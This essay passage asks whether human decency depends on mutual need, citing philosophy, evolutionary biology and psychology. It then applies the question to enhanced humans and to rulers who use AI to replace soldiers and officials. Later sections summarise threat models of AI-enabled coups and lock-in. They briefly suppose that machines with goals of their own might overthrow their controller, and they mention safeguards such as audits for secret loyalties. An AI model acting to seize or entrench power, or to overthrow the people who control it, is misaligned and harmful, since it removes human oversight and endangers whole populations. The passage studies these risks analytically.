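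Part of this argument depends on the tyrant's weakness. Socrates imagines a god carrying a rich man, his family and his fifty slaves off to a desert. In the city the man felt safe because other citizens would have come to his aid. In the desert, without those citizens, he would live in terror and have to flatter his slaves. Socrates thinks a tyrant lives like this all the time. A ruler strong enough to need no allies would not have these fears.

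Plato argued that injustice disorders a man's soul, but a calm and disciplined man might treat people cruelly without feeling any disorder. The philosopher David Sachs objected in 1963 that showing an orderly soul is good for its owner doesn't help unless it also stops him from robbing and killing. Plato didn't rely on good souls alone. His ideal rulers train until they are 50 and may not own land, houses or money.

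Hume relied on sympathy. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, which also contains his passage on the weak creatures, he defends human kindness against people who explain it as disguised self-interest. He gives the example of a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and dies of grief when the child dies. She cannot have nursed the child for her own advantage.

Compassion would therefore be the weak creatures' only protection, and Hume's own examples suggest that it is a poor one. Europeans, he wrote, thought themselves so superior to American Indians that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume also imagines people so self-sufficient that they never have to deal with one another. His conclusion that each would always put himself first depends not only on their self-sufficiency but also on his assumption that each loves only himself.

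In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum rejects mutual advantage as the basis of justice. She argues that bargaining theories confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. Everyone begins life helpless, many people end it that way, and some need more care throughout their lives than they could ever give back. She thinks they are owed justice because of their dignity, whatever they can offer in return, and accepts that this demands more benevolence than a bargain does. Her argument concerns what the strong owe and leaves open whether they will provide it.

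### How need could have produced care

Evolutionary biologists have asked how people came to have moral feelings at all. In 1971 Robert Trivers showed how natural selection could favour helping unrelated individuals who help in return. Let $c$ be the cost of helping, $b$ the benefit of being helped and $w$ the chance that the same two individuals meet again. If each stops helping a partner who cheats, continuing to help pays when

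$$wb > c$$

For example, if helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, it is in the helper's interest only if the chance of meeting again is above one third. For someone who never benefits from help, $b$ is zero, so helping others is never in their interest. Trivers thought that friendship, gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved to regulate these exchanges.

In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that fair sharing works best when people can choose their partners, because those who offer too little lose partners and those who offer too much get exploited. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by eating their mucus, and the larger fish then swim to another cleaner. Among the Chenchu, traditionally hunter-gatherers in India, a man usually has two or three other groups he could join, but if he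 is notorious for antisocial behaviour, none of them may keep him for long. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, replies that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, because people also compete to look like desirable partners and can be generous now to attract partners later.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave coalitions a larger role. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he described how members of small foraging societies mock, shun, desert or even kill a man who tries to dominate them. He later argued that such punishment favoured people with a conscience, since they were better at staying out of trouble. But he thought the wish to dominate had survived alongside conscience. His account therefore predicts worse behaviour than the other two from a ruler whom no coalition can stop.

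### Why a motive evolved and what it is for

Glaucon could be right about how morality arose but wrong about what moral people want. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet people who use contraception still feel it. Similarly, care for others may have evolved because cooperation benefited those who cooperated, and a person who has it may still care about people who can do nothing for him. Baumard and colleagues likewise distinguish "why" humans have morality from "how" it works in the mind.

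Evolution might have produced real care instead of calculation. Baumard and colleagues cite evidence that people judge partners by their apparent intentions, how much they give up to be kind and how spontaneous their kindness is. In one experiment, 122 school students played an anonymous dictator game and then guessed their classmates' decisions more accurately than chance. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another. If people are this hard to fool, being kind may have been the most reliable way to look kind. Gauthier made a similar argument for becoming someone who keeps a fair bargain even when he could profit by breaking it.

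But a sincere motive can switch off, as hunger does after a meal. Baumard and colleagues describe a theory in which people weigh a friend's or relative's welfare against their own according to how far their interests are linked. If that is right, someone could care sincerely about others and still care less once he stopped needing them. But the mind can only respond to signs that interests are linked, such as a long friendship, and these would remain after the need had gone, so a man who wins the lottery presumably still loves his friends the next morning.

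In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people who help want to relieve the other person's suffering or only their own discomfort at seeing it. Forty-four students watched a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching.

| What students believed about the woman | Offered to take her place when they could leave | Offered when they had to keep watching |
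|---|---|---|
| She was similar to them | 91% | 82% |
| She was different from them | 18% | 64% |

Most students who thought the woman was different from them helped only when they could not avoid seeing her. Those who thought she was similar helped even when they could have left, so they seem to have cared about her. Each group had only 11 students, and the experimenter could see what they chose. Still, the results are a reason to worry about rulers, who can nearly always avoid seeing their subjects and may think of them as very different from themselves.

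People can also continue to respect rules when doing so no longer benefits them. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, in *Why people follow rules* (2025), found that 55% to 70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that left them worse off, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. *New study helps explain why people cooperate when no one is looking* (2023) describes a simulation in which an urge to follow norms could evolve even though following them sometimes harms the individual. Neither finding is very reassuring about an unchecked ruler, because he makes the rules and can exempt himself from them.

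### Does decency need other people's approval?

Care and respect for rules might survive without any practical need for others but still depend on what others think. Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts in the hope of making AI safe, proposes a mechanism in *Social drives 2* (2025). He argues that people have an innate drive that makes approval feel good and disapproval feel bad, especially from friends and people they admire. Imagined approval also feels good, though less so. Someone who does a good deed in secret can enjoy the thought of how it would look, and Byrnes guesses that some people have thoughts like this 10,000 times a day.

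This would explain why people take pride in behaving well when nobody is watching. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that institutions depend on it. He estimates that roughly 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and doubts that checks and balances could work if everyone were constantly looking for a way around them. If he is right, Hume's advice to design a constitution for knaves works only because most of the people who run it are not knaves.

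Byrnes thinks the drive would, at first, still restrain someone who could no longer be punished. Someone who is certain he won't be caught may still feel that cheating is wrong, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays anxious even if he knows the spider can't get out. But Byrnes also holds, in *Social drives 1*, that people unlearn desires that no longer lead to any feeling of reward, so the restraint could therefore wear off with practice. It could also last if he goes on admiring people who would object to cruelty, because imagining their approval is itself rewarding.

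Powerful people can change whose approval they get. Byrnes points out that they choose their own company and find flatterers pleasant, while subordinates who were once frank are strongly tempted to please someone important. A ruler could therefore want approval as much as ever but get it for cruelty. One reader of Byrnes's work reported replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he had chosen. He said he began to feel proud of acts that benefited himself and was hardly affected by the deaths of people he loved. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes someone who still had a working conscience with different standards.

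Sympathy may need the same support. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, and Byrnes notes that a person can end that feeling by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is an enemy, unimportant or not really suffering. He thinks one reason people don't look away more often is that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. If so, a ruler who stopped caring what anyone thought would also find it easier to ignore suffering. Batson's experiments with students suggest that sympathy doesn't depend entirely on wanting admiration, at least when the person suffering seems similar to oneself.

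Byrnes's theory is speculative. He says that, to his knowledge, no one has yet found the brain cells it proposes, and much of his evidence comes from introspection and everyday life. But if he is even roughly right, part of a person's character is a need for other people's good opinion. Wealth and armies do not remove that need, which is why Washington could still want the respect of free citizens while he commanded an army.

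### People who cannot retaliate

How people treat those who can neither harm nor repay them is a partial test of these views. Infants are the best evidence that people care for others they don't need. They cannot bargain or take revenge, and most parents look after them devotedly. But parental instinct favours a parent's own children over everyone else's, so Baumard and colleagues do not count it as moral in itself. Greeks and Romans left unwanted babies outdoors to die or be picked up by strangers, and in many eighteenth-century European foundling hospitals most of the babies died.

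Enslaved people were not quite as helpless as Hume's creatures, since they could sometimes escape or revolt. Yet for centuries, owners who dealt honestly with their equals whipped and sold the people they enslaved, much as we would expect if decency comes from needing others. The abolition of slavery is harder to explain that way. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries' trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this cost the British nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years. The Africans it protected could offer little in return. But compassion did far more to move people who had no slaves than to make owners give theirs up. Most of the campaigners did not own slaves. The owners resisted, and Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation when it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

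Hume thought that animals were plainly in the position of his weak creatures. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which spend their lives in crowded sheds. Many of the same people spend a lot on their dogs, which have no more power over them than pigs do. Mutual need cannot explain the difference, since a pet is usually less useful than a pig. Affection and attention explain it better, because people live with their dogs but rarely see the pigs they eat.

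Some people also help distant strangers and expect nothing back. A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to someone they don't know. But such donors are rare, and rich countries spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid, some of it for their own strategic reasons. Hume thought people extend justice to foreigners as they deal with them more and find it useful to treat them justly. His account explains fairness between trading partners better than it explains kidney donation to strangers.

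The weak have one more protection, which Hume seems to have missed. Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume appears to assume the rules of the strong will not cover creatures who had no part in making them. But people who need one another can agree to protect someone who is of no use to any of them. In 1822, for example, the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, so a farmer who had nothing to fear from his ox had to fear the magistrate. Laws against beating children work the same way, and they protect a child only from adults whom other adults are strong enough to punish.

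## What remains when an enhanced person needs no one

A law against cruelty protects the weak only if somebody can enforce it against the strong. Nobody could enforce it against a person who could outwit every court and army and had no use for anyone's help. People in AI safety discuss this case because some of them hope to create enhanced people, humans whose intelligence is far above the present range thanks to genetic changes, brain implants or computers. The worry about such people has two premises:

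1. People are decent largely because they depend on one another.
2. A person with enough capability would no longer depend on anyone.

If both are true, a mind is not safe merely because it is human. An enhanced person might still be kind, but we would have little reason to expect it just because he is human.

The argument can also hold even if the first premise is doubtful. Many people probably do care sincerely about others, and they might go on caring about them after they stopped needing them. But nobody has observed an ordinary person who needed no one, so there is no evidence of whether such a person would stay decent.

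### The dispute over enhanced humans

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They write on their If Anyone Builds It page that such researchers would pose no major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They think an AI differs enormously from humans, even one trained to sound human.

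Yudkowsky and Soares propose fairly limited enhancement. The researchers would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, clever enough to notice when they were fooling themselves. They would design a superintelligence without becoming one themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares would also choose altruists, design their institution well, and enhance people only slowly. They expect the remaining problems to resemble those of any organisation whose members have goals of their own.

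The institution's incentives would restrain the researchers only while they needed the institution. If they stopped needing it, only their altruism would restrain them. That altruism is hard to verify beforehand, because candidates would have reason to display it while other people were deciding whether to enhance them. Suppose 30% of candidates would stay decent with great power, and 95% of those pass a test of altruism. If 60% of the others also pass, only about 40% of those who pass would stay decent.

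Other supporters of enhancement would not choose recipients by their character. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt defends human intelligence amplification (HIA) on the assumption that it becomes widely available. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why HIA might be harmful and says that restricting it to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

Critics have raised the problem of dependence in online debates about "superbabies", children whose parents use genetic technology to make them extremely intelligent. One suggests that people are nice when they are powerless because they have to be. People who worry about AI already accept that a confined AI's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act with a lot of power and little accountability. The critic thinks the same caution should apply to humans, especially given how people with better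 technology have treated those without it.

Defenders reply that nearly everyone is kind or at least harmless, even when free to do harm. They add that even a genius can't do much alone. His brain has to fit inside a skull, he needed years of care as a child, and he learned most of what he knows from other people. Critics answer that enhanced people could find one another and act together, and that greater intelligence would make ordinary human conflicts more destructive.

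Part of this disagreement comes from what each side compares enhanced people with. Defenders compare them with an AI that might kill everyone, and some critics concede that humans look much safer by that standard. But the critics also compare them with unenhanced people, and an enhanced person could be far safer than a misaligned AI and still be the most dangerous human who has ever lived.

### How much capability would end dependence?

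Enhancement alone would have to go very far before the second premise came true. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong amplification as a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. Von Neumann, already a world-class genius, still needed engineers to build his computer and farmers to grow his food, and so would someone a step or two beyond him.

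But a modest gain in intelligence could weaken the checks on a person long before that person stopped needing others. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the risk that society would be worse at understanding what very intelligent people were doing, noticing when they lied and punishing them for it. For example, a brilliant embezzler depends on his bank, but this doesn't restrain him if the bank can't work out where the money went.

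Machines could take the process much further, and the person who controlled them would not have to be enhanced. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. A dictator could replace soldiers and officials with an AI workforce loyal only to him, and then strikes and civil disobedience would no longer hurt him much. Finally, he could replace the allies who had helped him take power. Forethought estimates that if AI systems use computing power as efficiently as a human brain by 2030, a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

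These machines would remove a check on rulers as well as their need for other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which examines how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, argues that states serve people largely because they depend on people's participation. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and officials at every level use some discretion in carrying out the rules. In an essay that Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly writes that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the same essay names the empowerment of authoritarians as a danger.

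In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies this reasoning to the rich as well as to rulers. He recalls that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly to avoid strikes and riots, and supported public schools and health care because they needed capable workers. He then imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and pays other people for food, clothes and housework. With advanced robotics, it could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food, sewed its clothes and cleaned its house. The family would then need neither workers nor customers, and the state would find little to tax.

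Carvalho doubts that the elite's moral commitments would save everyone else, because he thinks such commitments grow out of regular contact and a shared identity. A feudal lord ranked far above his peasants, but he lived among the steward, clerk, butcher and blacksmith who kept his estate running, and custom bound him to them. A family served by robots could avoid such people altogether. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. However, contact may produce less kindness than he hopes, since the lord's daily contact with his peasants did not stop him from coercing them.

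Some economists expect people to stay useful. The writer Noah Smith argues that as long as the supply of AI is limited, its owners will use it where it has the greatest advantage and leave other well-paid work to people, even if AI could do that work better. But he allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be more profitable to use the energy for machines than for keeping people alive.

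Surveillance may be the area where machines are closest to replacing people. Watching a population used to take large numbers of informants, police officers and analysts. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay that shares many of Forethought's concerns, cites an index that found at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019. The US Department of Defense has also set up a programme to field thousands of autonomous military systems. Neither figure shows how many people the machines have replaced, and the essay points out that autonomous forces will still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation.

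A ruler who had automated all of this would depend on his machines. If they had goals of their own, they would have power over him by Emerson's definition, and Forethought accepts that they might eventually overthrow him. He would escape this dependence only if somebody had solved the alignment problem and aligned the machines to him personally.

He might also want things that machines can't give him, such as the admiration of people he respects. That would make him depend on those people, but it would protect few others, because a man can get all the admiration he wants from a few dozen friends.

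### From a small coalition to none

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of the problems that very rapid AI progress could cause, observes that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. A smaller coalition alone might not free up much money. In the worked example from selectorate theory, cutting the coalition from ten people to one only lowers the share of revenue the ruler must spend from 28% to about 25%, because a challenger could still offer that one person everything. But once the ruler doesn't need even that person, he doesn't have to spend anything.

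Selectorate theory predicts nothing about what a ruler does once he needs no one, because he has no supporters to pay and no challenger to outbid. He would be equally secure whether he spent all his revenue on palaces or all of it on hospitals, so only his preferences determine how he uses it.

Theories of justice have a similar gap. The philosopher John Rawls, like Hume, thought that questions of justice arise where people both can and must cooperate. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which discusses what would happen to political philosophy if AI systems counted as persons, suggests that the argument for accepting fair terms may fail where cooperation is unnecessary, even among agents who are fully able to accept them. The same would be true of a human who did not need to cooperate. He might still owe people justice, as Nussbaum argues, but he would gain nothing by treating them justly.

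Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to show when people lose their hold over a stronger party. The stronger party in the model is a population of AI systems, but if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place. Suppose, then, that it is a ruler who cares nothing for his people. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of full output that he could produce without them, and let $x_h$ be the share of resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI. If he gives them that share, he keeps $1-x_h$. He gains from cooperating on these terms only if he keeps more than he could produce alone:

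$$1 - x_h > \theta$$

This assumes that the share is also large enough to keep people working. Suppose machines make resources ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. A ruler who could produce 80% of full output alone would still gain from giving them that tenth, because he would keep 90%, but if he could produce 95% alone, he would have more without them.

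Even if he can produce everything alone, so that $\theta$ is 1, other people can still get acceptable terms if a conflict would destroy more than $x_h$ of his output, here a tenth. But a riot or a sabotaged power line can do only limited damage, which becomes a smaller fraction of his output as his machines improve. Mohseni concludes that once people can neither help nor hurt him enough to matter, they keep their old standard of living only if he cares about them.

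### Could generosity become cheap?

A ruler who needs no one may also have no one to fear. Past dictators had to guard against coups and revolts, and most could not have made everyone comfortable even if they wanted to. A ruler with machines to do the work and keep him safe could give everyone a good life with little sacrifice. Optimists conclude that he would need only slightly more goodwill than malice to do so. Mohseni cites a related argument by Matthew Barnett that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them.

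A simple model shows how much a little goodwill might achieve. Suppose the ruler divides a total $T$ between an amount $x$ for himself and an amount $y$ for everyone else, and wants to maximise

$$\ln(x) + a\,\ln(y)$$

The logarithms mean that doubling an amount adds the same value whether it is small or large, so each extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. The number $a$ is how much weight he gives to everyone else together, compared with himself. He does best when one more unit would be worth the same to him on either side:

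$$\frac{1}{x} = \frac{a}{y}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = ax \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{y}{T} = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

If $a$ is 0.1, everyone else gets about 9%. This would be miserable today, but it could be generous in a much richer world. The last three columns of the table show what everyone else would receive, as a multiple of the world's current output.

| Weight on others ($a$) | Others' share | Total output 10 times today's | 100 times | 1,000 times |
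|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 9 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

If output grew a hundredfold, a ruler who gave everyone else's welfare a hundredth of the weight he gave his own would leave them about as much as the whole world produces today. Even if the first premise is largely true and most decency comes from need, the little that remains might be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

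This result relies heavily on the ruler valuing each extra unit he keeps less than the last. Suppose instead that he values every unit equally, so that he maximises $x + a\ln(y)$. He then stops giving once everyone else has $y = a$. If the units are multiples of today's world output and $a$ is 0.1, everyone else receives a tenth of what the world produces now, however rich he becomes. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about AI with insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, its care for humans must approach perfect alignment for them to do as well as before.

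People tire of food and houses, but some ambitions have no natural limit. Someone who wants to settle as many planets as possible, or to build more than a rival, can always use more resources.

A wish for rank is worse. Suppose the ruler also enjoys being richer than other people, and the ratio between his wealth and theirs has weight $r$:

$$\ln(x) + a\,\ln(y) + r\,[\ln(x)-\ln(y)]$$

Everyone else's share falls to $(a-r)/(1+a)$. With $a$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.05, the share is about 4.5%, half what it was. If $r$ reaches 0.1, the share is zero, and above that he would pay to make people poorer. The optimistic argument is interesting because it needs only a weak concern for others, but a slight love of superiority is enough to cancel a concern that weak.

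A ruler served by machines would also lose nothing by being cruel. A king who killed his peasants lost their labour and taxes, so even a king who enjoyed killing had a reason to limit it. Some critics of enhancement fear such cruelty more than extinction, because a sadist with that much power could keep people suffering for as long as he liked. Sadists are probably rare, but many rulers have hated particular groups. The term $\ln(y)$ represents everyone else as one group that the ruler likes equally, but he might give 9% to his own nation and nothing to its neighbours.

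Under selectorate theory, a ruler who is completely secure may leave people free, because he has no revolt to fear and so no reason to ban demonstrations. But a ruler may also have strong views about how other people should live, as Mao did. A religious or political zealot could provide excellent food and medicine and still force everyone to worship as he does, because tolerance would mean giving up something he values.

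People already have many chances to be generous at little cost, and their record, from dictator games to foreign aid, is mixed. But they have bills to pay and rivals to worry about, so a ruler without those worries might be more generous. He would still have to notice who needed help, and people often avoid noticing when it is inconvenient. He could tell his machines to find these people and help them, but he would do so only if he already wanted them helped.

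### Who would gain such power, and would they change?

The ruler in the model could have any value of $a$, so it matters a great deal who he is. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. They have all had to compete for their positions, and seizing a country requires a further decision that most people would never make.

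Someone who took power with machines might not be as ruthless as past dictators, because they would not have to spend years intriguing against rivals or terrifying subordinates. They might win through technical foresight instead, so their values could be closer to an ordinary person's. This is speculation, and the people who tried to take power this way would still tend to be those who wanted to rule.

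*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that if enhancement is controversial, its first users may be unusually reckless, overconfident or ready to ignore other people's objections. Such parents might raise their enhanced children to share those attitudes. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by choosing altruists, but that would work only if their institution had the technology first and could stop others from using it.

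Even a good choice might not last. Raising someone's intelligence doesn't automatically make him wiser. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the danger to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Power also attracts flatterers, and machines built to please their owner could flatter him better than any courtier. If Byrnes is right about the importance of imagined approval, a man who spent his life with such machines might gradually stop admiring anyone who would object to cruelty.

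The decline that Melnick and colleagues found in long-serving leaders might not apply to an enhanced person who needs no one, because he would have no supporters whose loyalty could grow. But if leaders instead get worse because power changes their character, he would be at greater risk than any of them, since nobody could interrupt the change.

Until now, every unchecked ruler has eventually died. China could change course because Mao died and others took over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technology could let a regime keep the same values for an extremely long time. Surveillance and lie detection could expose disloyal people, and AI systems with permanent values would not waver as human supporters do. Forethought adds that a coup leader could leave AI systems to pursue his goals indefinitely. This greatly increases the harm $L$ that a bad unchecked ruler could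 do, so anyone would need more confidence in his character before trusting him.

A well-meaning ruler could use the same machines to guard against his own decline. He could have them warn him when his conduct no longer matched his original aims, or refuse certain orders however much he insisted. To do this, he would have to distrust his future self while he still had good values. The king of Bhutan did something similar when he asked his people to stop relying on kings, but his example is valuable partly because few rulers have followed it.

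### Substitutes for dependence

An enhanced person who no longer needed ordinary people might still need other enhanced people, or at least have reason to fear them. tsvibt argues for wide access to enhancement on the grounds that societies generally rely on a large majority to restrain the few who break its moral rules. If only a few people have a powerful technology, rule-breakers may capture it and escape control, or those who have it may start breaking the rules. If everyone has it, the majority grows stronger as well. Forethought similarly argues that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the most powerful AI systems.

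Wide access protects people better against domination than against destruction. Millions of enhanced people could stop one of them from making himself king, but perhaps not from releasing a disease. tsvibt notes in the same essay that it is usually easier to hurt than to help. The few who get the technology first would also have a head start, even if everyone gained access later, because children enhanced before birth will take about two decades to grow up.

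Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would concentrate enhanced people in one institution, where they would have to check each other. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 90% chance of staying decent. The table shows how the risk depends on what a bad member can do.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One person has all the power | 10% |
| Any one of the ten can do the harm alone | 65% |
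| It takes six of the ten to do it | about 1 in 7,000 |
| It takes six, but all ten go bad or stay good together | 10% |

Adding people therefore makes things much safer if each needs the others' consent, and much more dangerous if each can act alone. The risk in the last row is serious. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that an early group of enhanced people could form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and are slow to notice one another's faults. They would have gone through the same unusual experience, and outsiders might not understand them well enough to warn them. It would help to include members with different backgrounds and loyalties, and to give outsiders control of something the group needed, such as its computers.

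Even if the ten restrained each other perfectly, they could agree to exploit everyone else. Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition, but he also relied on a public that could dismiss the ambitious. Ordinary people would be like Hume's weak creatures, protected only if the enhanced people chose to make rules protecting them, as Parliament once did for cattle.

Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and Forethought wants to preserve that check by requiring the AI systems that replace them to obey the law even when a commander tells them not to. It also wants independent auditors to examine the systems for secret loyalties, armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. The requirement to obey the law would not constrain a ruler who could retrain the systems. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove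 many of the safeguards, but thinks he could not remove some of them on his own, such as oversight by another branch of government or contract terms that the software itself enforces.

All these arrangements have to be in place while rulers still need other people. Mohseni draws on research about the causes of war, which found that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. If a leader promises to share power once his machines can do everything, he will by then have nothing to lose by breaking his word, unless breaking it would trouble him. For now he needs engineers, soldiers and voters, and they can refuse to help until he accepts limits that he can't later undo alone. Forethought thinks even the most powerful leaders have reason to agree, because none of them yet knows who would win.
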